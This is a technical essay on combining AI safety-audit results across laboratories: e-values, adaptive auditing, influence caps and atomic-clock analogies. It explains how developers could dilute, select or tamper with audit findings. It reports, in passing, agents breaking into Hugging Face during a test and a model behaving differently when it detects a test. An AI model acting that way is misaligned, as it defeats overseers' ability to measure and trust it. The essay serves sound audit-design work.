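E-values avoid the difficulty by replacing the p-value with a different measure of evidence. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the return on a one-unit bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, and a return of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. A large return is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. To test at significance level α, the analyst rejects the null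 hypothesis when the e-value is at least 1/α.

For pass-or-fail cases, the simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio. Suppose an auditor bets that the failure rate is 6% rather than 5%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2, and each pass multiplies it by 0.94 / 0.95 = 0.989. At a true rate of 5% the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 0.989 = 1, and at any lower rate it is below 1.

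Multiplying e-values remains valid when later testing depends on earlier results. Once B has reported, C's e-value still has an expected value of at most 1, however many cases the regulator now gives C. If B's e-value is 5, for example, the expected product is at most 5. Averaged over all the values B might have produced, the expected product is at most B's own expected value, which is at most 1. In betting terms, C stakes the money B ended with, and no rule for sizing the next bet can make a fair game profitable on average. The chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is also at most 5%, so the regulator can check it after every case.

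| Laboratory | E-value for a bet on 6% | E-value for a bet on 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.90 | 8.06 |
| B | 4.73 | 9.94 |
| C | 0.096 | 0.000003 |
| Product of all three | 1.32 | 0.0003 |

Neither product is close to 20, so we do not reject compliance, and square-root weights lead to the same conclusion. When all the laboratories make the same bet, the product depends only on the total numbers of failures and passes, so it gives every case equal influence without weights. It also allows sample sizes to depend on results, which the combined score does not.

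The auditor has to choose the bet before seeing the cases it applies to, and the choice matters a great deal. With the bet on 7.5%, the product of A's and B's e-values is 80. If A and B had reported first, the regulator could have declared the model non-compliant without commissioning C. That would be a legitimate use of the method, but it would look odd beside C's later result, and if C had reported first, the product would never have reached 20. E-values limit how often a compliant model is wrongly declared non-compliant, but the verdict can still depend on the order of testing.

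Multiplication fails when the e-values overlap. If C reran B's 400 prompts and got the same results, the expected product for a model at the limit, with the bet on 7.5%, would be about 187 instead of at most 1, because the regulator would count the same results twice. Less extreme forms of dependence, such as shared prompts or a shared AI judge, weaken the guarantee in the same way. The regulator should then take an average, whose expected value is at most 1 however the e-values are related. A weighted average is also valid if the weights add up to 1 and nobody chose them after seeing the results. Averaging makes the test much less sensitive, however. With equal weights and three laboratories, one laboratory's e-value would have to reach 60 if the other two found nothing. In the running example, the average is 2.6 for the bet on 6% and 6.0 for the bet on 7.5%.

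Flexibility reduces power even when multiplication is valid. At a true failure rate of 6%, the fixed test on 3,000 cases with square-root weights rejects compliance 79% of the time. An e-value with the bet on 6%, the true rate, reaches 20 about 50% of the time if the regulator looks only once, at the end, and about 63% of the time if the regulator checks after every case and stops as soon as it reaches 20. If the bet is on 7.5% instead, the e-value tends to shrink as the cases accumulate.

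In return, the regulator can stop early when a model is much worse than the rule allows. At a true rate of 8%, the e-value from the bet on 6% would reach 20 after about 640 cases on average, so the audit would seldom need all 3,000. A regulator who can fix every laboratory's size beforehand and expects a close result should keep the combined score. E-values are worth the trade-off when nobody can say in advance how long the testing will last.

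### Audits that choose each case from the last result

Skilled auditors do more than change a sample size. They look for a weakness, follow it up, and stop when they are satisfied. *Adaptive auditing* uses e-values to draw valid conclusions from this kind of search. It tests two opposing null hypotheses, which differ from the one in the running example because cases chosen for their difficulty reveal little about the average failure rate. The null hypothesis in the model's favour is that the model meets a performance threshold on every group of inputs above a minimum size, which the experiments set at 5% of all inputs. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's search will converge on a failing group within a set number of cases.

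Rejecting the model's null hypothesis shows that a failing group exists, while rejecting the auditor's null hypothesis shows only that the model has passed this auditor's search. The two conclusions become exact opposites only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor can find a failing group whenever one exists.

A search usually begins with poor guesses, which would lose most of the stake before the auditor found anything. The researchers therefore divide the stake among bets that start at different points in the audit, so the late-starting bets are still intact when the search succeeds. The combined result is a weighted average of e-values, with weights fixed in advance. The researchers also let the auditor revise the predicted failure rate after each case, using only earlier results.

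The first test of the method used science questions and a simulated model with a weakness in chemistry. The version with both refinements detected the weakness more often than the other adaptive versions. An auditor who knew where the weakness lay could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. The second test used an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of cases overall, but on as few as 58% in some categories. Without being given the categories, the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

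A few cases can be enough because a concentrated weakness produces failures quickly. If the permitted failure rate is 5% and an auditor bets on a rate of 50% in a suspect group, two failures in four cases would be enough, since they give a likelihood ratio of 10 × 10 × 0.526 × 0.526, or about 28.

Clearing a model takes longer. The researchers prove that before the budget runs out, no valid test of the auditor's null hypothesis can have more power than its false-alarm rate, because the auditor might still find a failure. Better auditors needed more cases to pass a sound model. Weaker auditors, which used a fixed sampling plan, often passed models that had a failing group. Those verdicts were mathematically correct because they concerned only the auditors' own searches, but a regulator could easily mistake them for proof that the models were safe.

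## How a developer could shift the result through the weights

Fixing the weights in advance stops anyone from fitting them to the results, but a developer may still influence the numbers that go into them. The argument that square-root weights invite this has four premises:

1. A laboratory's influence grows with its number of cases.
2. The developer can affect that number.
3. The added cases are easier for the model than the others, or less informative.
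4. Nobody corrects for the difference.

The argument depends on the premise that the extra cases are easier. Extra cases drawn honestly from the same population bring the combined score closer to the truth, whoever arranged them, so in the long run they help a developer only if its model complies.

### Diluting a bad result

Laboratories A and B together found 41 failures in 500 cases, 16 more than the limit allows. Their combined score under square-root weights is 73.4 / √500 = 3.28, well into non-compliance. A third laboratory with a Z score of 0 adds nothing to the numerator, but each of its cases adds 1 to the sum under the square root. With about 1,492 cases, it brings the score below 1.645. Its influence share is then 75%, and a finding that had a p-value of 0.0005 no longer counts against the model. Laboratory C had 2,500 cases, about a thousand more than it needed.

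If the weights equalled the numbers of cases, 597 cases would be enough. Equal weights stop a laboratory's influence from depending on its size, but they let a developer dilute the result with even fewer cases. A and B alone score 3.57 under equal weights, and every new laboratory with a Z score of 0 adds 1 to the sum under the root, however small it is. Eight of them bring the score down to 1.60. Each could run 20 cases and find one failure, so 160 cases would be enough, compared with 1,492 under square-root weights. The result is therefore hardest to dilute under square-root weights, even though they give larger laboratories more influence.

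### Splitting and merging laboratories

The number of laboratories matters under equal weights because one large laboratory can become several small ones. To see how this works in general, let each weight be the number of cases raised to a power a, so that a = 0 gives equal weights, a = 1/2 gives square-root weights and a = 1 gives weights equal to n. A laboratory with n cases and e failures beyond the limit has a Z score of e / (σ√n), where σ is the case-level standard deviation of 0.218. It therefore contributes

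n^a × e / (σ√n) = (e / σ) × n^(a − 1/2)

to the numerator of the combined score. If it splits into m equal laboratories, each has n/m cases and, on average, e/m excess failures. Their m contributions add up to

(e / σ) × n^(a − 1/2) × m^(1/2 − a)

so splitting multiplies the contribution by m^(1/2 − a). In the denominator, the squared weight n^(2a) becomes m × (n/m)^(2a), which is larger by a factor of m^(1 − 2a), the square of the factor in the numerator. Splitting a laboratory thus has the same effect as multiplying its weight by m^(1/2 − a).

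Only a = 1/2 makes this factor 1 for every m. With equal weights, the factor is √m, so a laboratory that splits into four doubles its weight. With weights equal to n, the factor is 1/√m, so four equal laboratories that merge double their joint weight. The table shows the combined score for the running example when the same 2,500 cases at C, with the same 125 failures, come from one, five or twenty laboratories.

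| Weights | C as one laboratory | Five laboratories of 500 cases | Twenty laboratories of 125 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.91 | 1.91 | 1.08 |
| Square root of number of cases | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Number of cases | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.72 |

Under either of the other rules, how the testing is divided among organisations can reverse the verdict. Changing the division would not require new organisations if the rules let one laboratory submit its results for each language or month as separate audits.

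Splitting is not harmful in itself, however. If all the laboratories draw their cases from the same population, dividing C into twenty raises the efficiency of equal weights from 71% to 97%, because the laboratories are then closer in size. Very small laboratories are an exception, because adding them can lose information under equal weights. With those weights, A and B are together worth 450 cases, and adding eight honest laboratories of 20 cases each lowers the total to 433. Square-root weights never lose information in this way.

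### What developers control

A developer controls the access that testing requires, so it rarely needs to dictate a laboratory's sample size. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews their models, which experts see as a threat to the reviewers' independence. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Both had said publicly that evaluators should have editorial independence. Under one proposal, the companies' employees would observe evaluators who work on their premises.

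An inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how such control works. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the range of dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for, and ruled out all others, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own staff. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry.

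OpenAI's decisions also determined how much the researchers could examine. It first invited them for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 selected by a broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300. The rate limit on the AI model that helped them read the transcripts rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens, or fragments of text, per minute. METR took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

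This evidence supports the premise that developers can affect n, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used its control to improve the result. Each change gave the researchers more evidence, and they praised OpenAI for sharing it. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. The researchers reconstructed one incident and did not estimate a failure rate, but a rate limit would restrict an audit's sample size just as directly.

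A developer can gain as much by limiting the number of cases a strict laboratory tests as by increasing the number a lenient one tests. In the running example, if limits on access had kept B to 200 cases and B had found the same failure rate of 7.5%, the combined score would have been 0.95 instead of 1.34.

How much such limits matter depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their number of queries, computing capacity, and access to the audited model's internal workings. One task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. For auditors with enough computing capacity, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only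 0.01 to 0.03. A failure rate is also an average of outputs, so the same pattern probably holds for it.

The order reversed when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different input. The measure was the probability that the auditor would rate a substituted answer as more suspicious than an honest one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. With access only to the model's predictions, it stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made. It rose by 0.08 when the auditor could also see the raw score behind each prediction, and by a further 0.06 with the network's last internal layer and 0.05 with its first.

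Results on a third task, detecting lies by four language models, were between those of the first two. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no internal access scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer scored 0.92. Scores fell on kinds of lie that the auditor had not seen in training, from an average of 0.99 to 0.67 with full access.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over these resources, for instance by trading internal access for more queries. This trade looks good for a failure-rate audit because it would give the laboratory a large n, but the laboratory would have no way to tell from the answers alone whether they were genuine. The first two tasks used small artificial classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures would not carry over to a frontier model.

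### Whether the added cases are easier

Suppose the model's true failure rate is 8.2%, the rate A and B found in their pooled cases. If the developer has a third laboratory run 1,492 more cases from the same population, that laboratory will find about 122 failures, not 75. The combined score will rise to about 6.5 instead of falling below 1.645.

Even if A and B overestimated the rate by chance and the true rate is only 6%, the developer gains very little. The expected score falls from 3.28 to a minimum of 3.04 when the third laboratory runs 600 cases, then rises again. If the true rate is 4%, the model complies and the score correctly keeps falling. Controlling n therefore gives the developer of a non-compliant model little lasting advantage, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones.

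Easier cases change the calculation completely:

| Failure rate in the added cases | Cases needed to bring A and B's score below 1.645 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,492 |
| 4% | 479 |
| 3% | 295 |
| 0% | 139 |

A test set can understate a model's failure rate even if only some of its cases are easy. A model that fails on 8.2% of ordinary cases will appear to fail on 5% if it never fails on 39% of the prompts. Such a mixture could arise innocently, for instance if a laboratory padded its test set with routine customer questions. Near-copies of an easy prompt would also lower the apparent failure rate if the regulator counted each one as a separate case.

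Cases can also become easier because the developer has learned from earlier ones. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers who connect their models to the site can collect the prompts that users send. In their own trial, entering three versions of a model instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then fine-tuned models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits for other tasks.

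LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI judge and doesn't represent the live site. That is a reasonable defence of the leaderboard, but not of audits, many of which also use fixed questions and AI judges. A laboratory that reuses its prompts may therefore see a model's failure rate fall even though the model has become no safer.

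### Choosing which results to report

A developer can also get a favourable result without using easier cases, by commissioning several audits and reporting only the best. If a model's true failure rate is 8.2%, a laboratory testing 20 cases would find at most one failure about half the time. The developer would therefore need to commission about sixteen such audits and suppress half of the reports to get the eight favourable ones from tiny laboratories that reverse the verdict under equal weights.

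Each suppressed report costs more at a larger laboratory, but the advantage in standard errors is the same. For a model at the limit, the lowest of ten independent Z scores averages −1.54, whether each laboratory ran 100 cases or 2,500. Square-root weights give a larger laboratory's score more influence, so reporting only the lowest score from ten audits of C's size would lower the combined score by about 1.4, compared with 0.28 for ten audits of A's size. For a model with a true failure rate of 6%, selection at C would reduce the chance of detection from 79% to about 18%.

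Developers can make the same kind of choice among versions of a model. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. The researchers simulated the benefit of this selection by drawing each variant's score at random. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper, and about 50 points from 20 in another.

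They also entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of variance and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as capacity allowed. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in the leaderboard's defence, adds that the bias grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants and shrinks as votes accumulate. The note also says that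 the simulation mixes real differences between variants with chance. A benchmark is meant to identify the better variant, so only the part of a variant's lead that comes from chance is a bias.

The critics and the defenders are both partly right. A gap of 17 points between identical copies is about what chance would produce, since each score had a standard error of roughly 11 points. But a developer who may publish the higher of two scores gains about 6 points on average from chance in this case. LMArena's figure of 11 points hardly matters in a ranking, but the same selection matters more in an audit. The best of 50 identical models scores about 2.25 standard errors above average, which is more than enough to pass a test with a threshold of 1.645. More votes don't prevent this, because they shrink the bias in points and the standard error in the same proportion.

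Fresh data reduces the bias. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release. If the developer had also used 2,000 votes to choose the version, adding the new votes would halve the bias in points, but the bias measured in standard errors would fall only to 71% of its original size. A test that used only the new votes would not have this bias.

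An audit is also harder if the developer does not disclose how its versions really differ. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. A developer that sends laboratories a cautious version and releases a more permissive one would bias every laboratory's result in the same direction, and no choice of weights could correct the bias.

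Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, examine how far a developer can shift a result through its choice of model, even if it discloses the model it chose. In what they call soft manipulation, a developer trains many models of nearly equal accuracy by ordinary means and presents the one that gives the desired answer. They tried this on four datasets about credit, income and criminal justice. Using models whose main measure of error was at most 1% worse than the reference model's, they could reverse the decision for 4.6% to 48.5% of individuals, depending on the dataset. They also tested an aggregate figure, the share of California's risk of extreme wildfire growth that is due to climate change. The reference model gave 0.32, and others of similar accuracy gave values from −0.11 to 0.48. When models had to pass several measures of quality at once, the range narrowed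 to between 0.01 and 0.32.

In hard manipulation, the developer edits the finished model's parameters directly. An auditor who receives the training data and code can discover this edit but not soft manipulation, in which the disclosed code does produce the disclosed model. Only a preregistered plan for choosing the model would expose soft manipulation. These experiments used small prediction models, and none measured a language model's failure rate. They do show why identical findings at several laboratories are weak evidence that the developer chose its model fairly, since every laboratory would be testing the same favourably chosen model.

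### Changing answers during the audit

A dishonest developer could also alter some answers before a laboratory sees them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers audits that measure the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. With 400 queries divided equally between the groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of 0.01. Failure-rate audits are also vulnerable to this. Replacing 8 of A and B's 41 failures with acceptable answers would lower their score from 3.28 to just under 1.645.

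A failure counts equally at every laboratory only if the weights are the square roots of the numbers of cases. With any other weights, a developer can shift the combined score most by changing answers at a particular laboratory. Under equal weights, that is the smallest laboratory, and changing five answers at A would lower the three-laboratory score from 2.91 to 1.59. If the weights equal the numbers of cases, it is the largest laboratory.

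Godinot and colleagues recall a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators' sample looked clean because Meta knew what was in it.

To prevent this, the researchers hide the audit cases in a larger pool. The auditor and the developer first agree on the pool, and the developer commits to an answer for every case in it. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random sample by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which answers someone looked up. The auditor knows the correct responses to a few of the sampled cases in advance and checks those for tampering.

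In their example, the audit has 400 cases and the pool has 2,000. By their formula, a developer that changed 220 answers in the pool would have at least a 95% chance of hiding the gap of 0.01. If the auditor used five check cases and the developer had an 80% chance of not recognising each one, the auditor would detect the changes about 37% of the time, compared with 2% if the developer changed two answers in an ordinary audit. But the formula gives a sufficient number of changes, and fewer could work. By a normal approximation, about 85 would be enough if half of all decisions are favourable, and the chance of detection would then be about 16%. In the researchers' tests on three datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the probability of detection, but the probability remained very low on a dataset where one group was only 8% of the pool.

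A model can also behave differently at one laboratory without anyone altering its answers, for example because it detects that laboratory's style of test. Under square-root weights, this shifts the combined score far more if it happens at C than at A, as any bias does. An auditor cannot tell from the failure rates alone whether C's prompts were easier or the model behaved better than usual there.

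The regulator can separate the two explanations by giving every laboratory the same secret prompts to mix in with its own. If C's own prompts are just easier, the model should fail on the shared ones equally often at every laboratory. Suppose instead that it fails on five shared prompts at the other laboratories but passes them at C, and no shared prompt shows the reverse. The probability that all five differences would favour C by chance is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. Laboratories would have to repeat some prompts to allow for ordinary variation in the model's answers, agree on grading, and replace the prompts before the developer could learn them.

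### Whether anyone corrects for it

A heterogeneity test can detect some forms of dilution. If a third laboratory runs 1,500 cases and finds a failure rate of exactly 5%, the heterogeneity statistic Q for A, B and the new laboratory is 10.1 (p = 0.006), and a regulator who calculated it would know that the laboratories disagreed. With the eight laboratories of 20 cases instead, Q is 4.7 with 9 degrees of freedom (p = 0.86), because results from laboratories that small are compatible with almost any failure rate. Equal weights therefore let a developer dilute the result with fewer cases and make the dilution harder to detect.

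No AI audit scheme yet uses the weighted Z method, so nobody can know whether its regulator would make this check. Rules for other statistical models give little reason to expect it. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields such as hiring, credit, insurance and forensic DNA analysis. Every field required some documentation, and in most of them regulators or courts could ask to test the model or to see its data and code. None required developers to register in advance how they would choose a model. The premise that nobody corrects for easier cases or selected results is therefore plausible for now, but it would no longer hold if a regulator closed this gap in the rules.

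### When the developer has to prove compliance

If the null hypothesis is that the model does not comply, the developer needs a combined score below −1.645, and a laboratory with a Z score of 0 makes that harder to reach. Suppose C alone had found 100 failures in 2,500 cases, giving a score of −2.29, which would prove compliance. Another laboratory with a Z score of 0 would undo that proof if it ran 2,363 cases. Splitting C's actual result into twenty under equal weights would not help the developer either, because it moves the score towards zero but never below it.

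Adding easier cases still works, but the developer needs more of them. It needs 553 cases with no failures to turn A and B's results into a proof of compliance, compared with 139 to escape a finding of non-compliance. If 4% of the added cases fail, those numbers rise to 4,007 and 479. Changing answers is also harder, because the developer would have to replace 25 of A and B's 41 failures instead of 8. The developer now has a reason to offer large samples, though it would still prefer the strictest laboratories to have small ones.

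Selective reporting becomes more dangerous because a lucky result now clears the model. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one audit. If the developer commissions ten audits and reports only the best, the model's chance of passing rises to 40%.

A refusal to cooperate is harder to handle, because a laboratory without access has no Z score and drops out of the formula. In the running example, the combined score falls from 1.34 to 0.85 without A, and to 0 without A and B, so turning away strict laboratories moves the score in the developer's favour under either burden of proof. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes the dilemma for anyone who rates developers. If the assessor makes a best guess about what is undisclosed, a developer whose practices are worse than expected does better by disclosing nothing, but if the assessor assumes the worst, the developer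 can dismiss the rating as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers on safety, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little, and some employees of Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

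## Caps on the influence of a single laboratory

A cap is an upper limit on one laboratory's influence share. Because it is set in advance, it limits how far a large laboratory can dilute the others' findings without the regulator having to notice the dilution and argue about it.

### How to apply a cap

The regulator starts from square-root weights and lowers only those that are too large:

1. Set each laboratory's squared weight equal to its number of cases, or to its effective number if the cases are not independent.
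2. Calculate the influence shares from the squared weights and find every laboratory above the cap.
3. Lower the squared weights of those laboratories until each one's share equals the cap.
4. Recalculate the shares. Lowering one share raises the others, so if another laboratory is now above the cap, repeat step 3 with that laboratory included.
5. Calculate the combined score with the new weights in both the numerator and the denominator.

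In step 3, if m laboratories are above a cap of k and the squared weights of the remaining laboratories add up to U, each capped laboratory gets a squared weight of kU / (1 − mk).

Suppose the cap in the running example is 50%. C has an influence share of 83%, and the squared weights of A and B add up to 500, so C's squared weight falls from 2,500 to 0.5 × 500 / 0.5 = 500. The shares are now 10%, 40% and 50%, and the procedure stops. C's Z score is zero, so the numerator is still 73.4, but the denominator falls from √3,000 to √1,000. The combined score becomes 2.32, with a p-value of 0.01, and the regulator declares the model non-compliant. The score would still be 1.34 if the denominator were left at √3,000.

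A 40% cap requires a second round of capping. Lowering C's share to 40% raises B's to 48%, so both need to be capped, and each gets a squared weight of 200.

| Weights | C's influence share | Combined score | p-value | Information kept | Power at a true rate of 6% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of number of cases | 83% | 1.34 | 0.09 | 100% | 79% | Compliance stands |
| Capped at 50% | 50% | 2.32 | 0.01 | 87% | 74% | Non-compliant |
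| Capped at 40% | 40% | 2.68 | 0.004 | 79% | 71% | Non-compliant |
| Equal | 33% | 2.91 | 0.002 | 71% | 67% | Non-compliant |

The fifth column uses the efficiency formula. The 3,000 cases are worth 2,618 under the 50% cap and 2,133 under equal weights. C's cases alone are worth 2,500, so the cap does better than using only C, while equal weights do worse. Lyu and colleagues similarly found, in simulations of disease surveillance with five sites, that using only the largest site beat an unweighted combination when that site had at least about 65% of the counts.

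A cap gives no reason to revise the standard errors, so it leaves the Z scores unchanged, unlike the corrections for near-copies and between-laboratory variation.

The lowest possible cap is one third with three laboratories and one half with two, and at that cap every laboratory has equal weight. The regulator has to choose the cap before seeing any results, because choosing it afterwards could let the regulator choose the verdict. In the running example, any cap below about 75% reverses the verdict that square-root weights give.

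### What a cap stops

Laboratories A and B alone have a combined score of 3.28. Adding a laboratory with a Z score of 0 multiplies this by the square root of one minus the new laboratory's influence share. Under a 50% cap, the score therefore cannot fall below 3.28 × √0.5 = 2.32, however many cases the new laboratory runs. Without a cap, 1,492 cases were enough to clear the model.

The protection is weaker if the new laboratory's failure rate is below the limit. A laboratory that finds no failures in 139 easy cases also brings the score below 1.645, but its influence share is only 22%, so the cap never applies to it.

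A cap also limits only a laboratory's weight, and a small bias at a very large laboratory produces a large Z score. Suppose the new laboratory runs 10,000 cases and a lenient grader gives it a failure rate of 4%. Its Z score is −4.59, and the combined score is −0.92 with the cap and −3.76 without it. The cap prevents the laboratory from proving compliance on its own, but the model is still not found non-compliant. The ceiling on effective cases set by between-laboratory variation gives more protection here because it also shrinks the Z score.

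A laboratory can avoid the cap by splitting. If C became two laboratories with 1,250 cases each, each would have an influence share of 42%, neither would exceed 50%, and the score would return to 1.34. Affiliated laboratories therefore have to share one cap. The regulator adds up their squared weights, applies the cap to the total, and reduces each member's squared weight by the same factor. The two halves of C would then have squared weights of 250 each, and the score would be 2.32 again. Common ownership is the obvious test of affiliation. Arguably, laboratories that have different owners but use the same AI judge should also be grouped, since they share its errors.

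### When the large laboratory is right

If every laboratory measures the failure rate correctly, a cap fixed in advance leaves the false-alarm rate at 5% and reduces power only slightly. The loss of power is greater if the small laboratories are wrong and the large one is right.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 5% and C measures it correctly, but strict graders at A and B raise the measured rates there to 7%. The regulator would wrongly reject compliance 22% of the time with square-root weights, 43% of the time with a 50% cap and 48% of the time with equal weights.

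Now suppose that the true rate is 7%, A and B measure it correctly, and C's lenient grader lowers the rate it measures to 5%. The laboratories would report the same kinds of results as before, so the same three percentages are now the chances of catching a non-compliant model. The cap roughly doubles the chance of rejection in both cases, so it is an improvement only if the regulator has more reason to fear leniency at the large laboratory than strictness at the small ones.

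When the developer bears the burden of proof, a cap can also keep a good model from passing. If C finds 100 failures in 2,500 cases and A and B both have Z scores of 0, square-root weights give a combined score of −2.09, which is low enough to prove compliance. With a 50% cap, the score is −1.62, just above the required −1.645.

### Maximum weights for atomic clocks

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) calculates Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) from a weighted average of about 420 atomic clocks in 85 laboratories. More stable and predictable clocks get higher weights, but no clock's weight can exceed 6/N, where N is the number of clocks, according to Panfilo's *UTC and UTCr algorithms*. With 420 clocks, the maximum is about 1.4% per clock.

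BIPM adopted this form of cap after trying others. Thomas and Azoubib (1996), in *Upper Limit of Weights in TAI Computation*, compared two kinds of limit on clock weights in International Atomic Time (TAI), the scale on which UTC is based. An absolute limit treats no clock as more stable than a stated level, regardless of the other clocks. A relative limit gives no clock more than a stated fraction of the total weight. They found the relative limit more robust but harder to calculate.

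BIPM had always used the absolute limit, which stopped working when clocks improved. From 1993, about 100 clocks of a new commercial model entered the calculation, and nearly all received the maximum weight, so the average no longer favoured the best clocks. BIPM multiplied the limit by 2.5 in May 1995, but the problem had returned by 1997, when Thomas and Azoubib's *Proposals for Updating TAI Algorithm* recommended a relative limit.

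With an absolute limit, an audit would count no laboratory as having run more than, say, 500 cases. In the running example, this gives the same weights as the 50% cap. It is simpler because each laboratory's weight does not depend on which others take part. But if every laboratory ran more than 500 cases, they would all count equally, as the new clocks did. And if A and B had run only 50 cases each, C would still have an influence share of 83%.

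The relative limit needed adjusting too. BIPM fixed it at 0.7% in 1998, and over the next two and a half years an average of 70% of the clocks reached it. Azoubib (2001), in *A revised way of fixing an upper limit to clock weights*, also noticed that a fixed percentage fails if there are too few clocks, because their weights can no longer add up to 100%. At 0.7%, that would happen with fewer than 143. Azoubib therefore proposed a limit of A/N, where A is a constant, and tested three values on real clock data:

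| Constant A | Maximum weight | Share of clocks at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95% | 41% |
| 2.5 | 1.19% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.43% | 18% |

All three made the time scale more stable than the fixed limit had. Azoubib rejected 3 in favour of 2.5 because 18% of the clocks seemed too few for the scale to rely on. BIPM started with 2 in January 2001 to avoid a sudden change, but has since become more willing to favour the best clocks. The constant was 4 in 2020, when 63 to 68 clocks reached the maximum weight each month, according to BIPM's *Statistical data on the weights attributed to the clocks in 2020*. It is now 6.

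An audit can use a rule of this form but needs a different constant, because a constant of 6 would not restrict any laboratory in an audit with six or fewer. For three laboratories, a 50% cap corresponds to a constant of 1.5.

UTC also caps the weight of each clock but not the total weight of each laboratory, so a few laboratories can hold most of the weight. In July 2025, the Chinese laboratory NTSC had 21.4% of the total, the Russian laboratory SU had 19.3% and the US Naval Observatory had 14.7%, which together made up more than half. NTSC would need about 15 clocks at the maximum weight to reach its share. The cap is meant to protect UTC from a single faulty clock, and it does. A similar cap on each laboratory in an audit would not protect the result from an organisation that owned many laboratories.

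A smaller time scale in the Americas caps each laboratory's weight, which is closer to what an audit needs. *A New Algorithm for Clock Weights for the SIM Time Scale*, by López, Lombardi and colleagues, describes the rules in force from February 2012, when eight laboratories contributed. A laboratory that combines several clocks can have up to 40% of the weight, a laboratory with a single caesium clock can have up to 10%, and a laboratory without a caesium clock has none. The designers wanted to avoid depending on any single clock. The US laboratory, NIST, was usually near its 40% limit.

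A regulator could likewise set a higher cap for laboratories that had shown they grade accurately. The algorithm also reduces a clock's weight when its frequency departs from that of the combined scale, but a regulator could not copy this rule. In an audit, it would mean setting weights from the results, which would penalise a laboratory for finding failures the others had missed.

### Cut-offs between national measurement institutes

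National measurement institutes regularly measure the same object and combine their results into a reference value. They usually weight each result by one divided by the square of the institute's reported uncertainty, so an institute can gain influence by claiming to be very precise.

The guidelines of CCPR (2019), the international committee for measurements of light, make a weighted mean with a cut-off the default method. The cut-off is the average of the reported uncertainties that are no larger than the median. With ten institutes, it is usually the average of the five smallest. Any uncertainty below the cut-off counts as equal to it in the weighting, so an institute gains little weight by reporting an implausibly small uncertainty.

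In the running example, the median standard error is B's 1.09 points, so the cut-off is the average of that and C's 0.44, or 0.76 points. If the regulator used this cut-off to set the squared weights, C would be weighted as if it had 816 cases. Its influence share would be 62% and the combined score would be 2.02, again enough to reject compliance.

This rule is attractive because nobody has to choose a percentage. But it works less well with only three laboratories, because C's own standard error is one of the two averaged to set the cut-off, and it pulls the cut-off down. If C ran an unlimited number of cases and its failure rate stayed at 5%, its results would count as 1,600 cases and the score would fall to 1.60, below the threshold.

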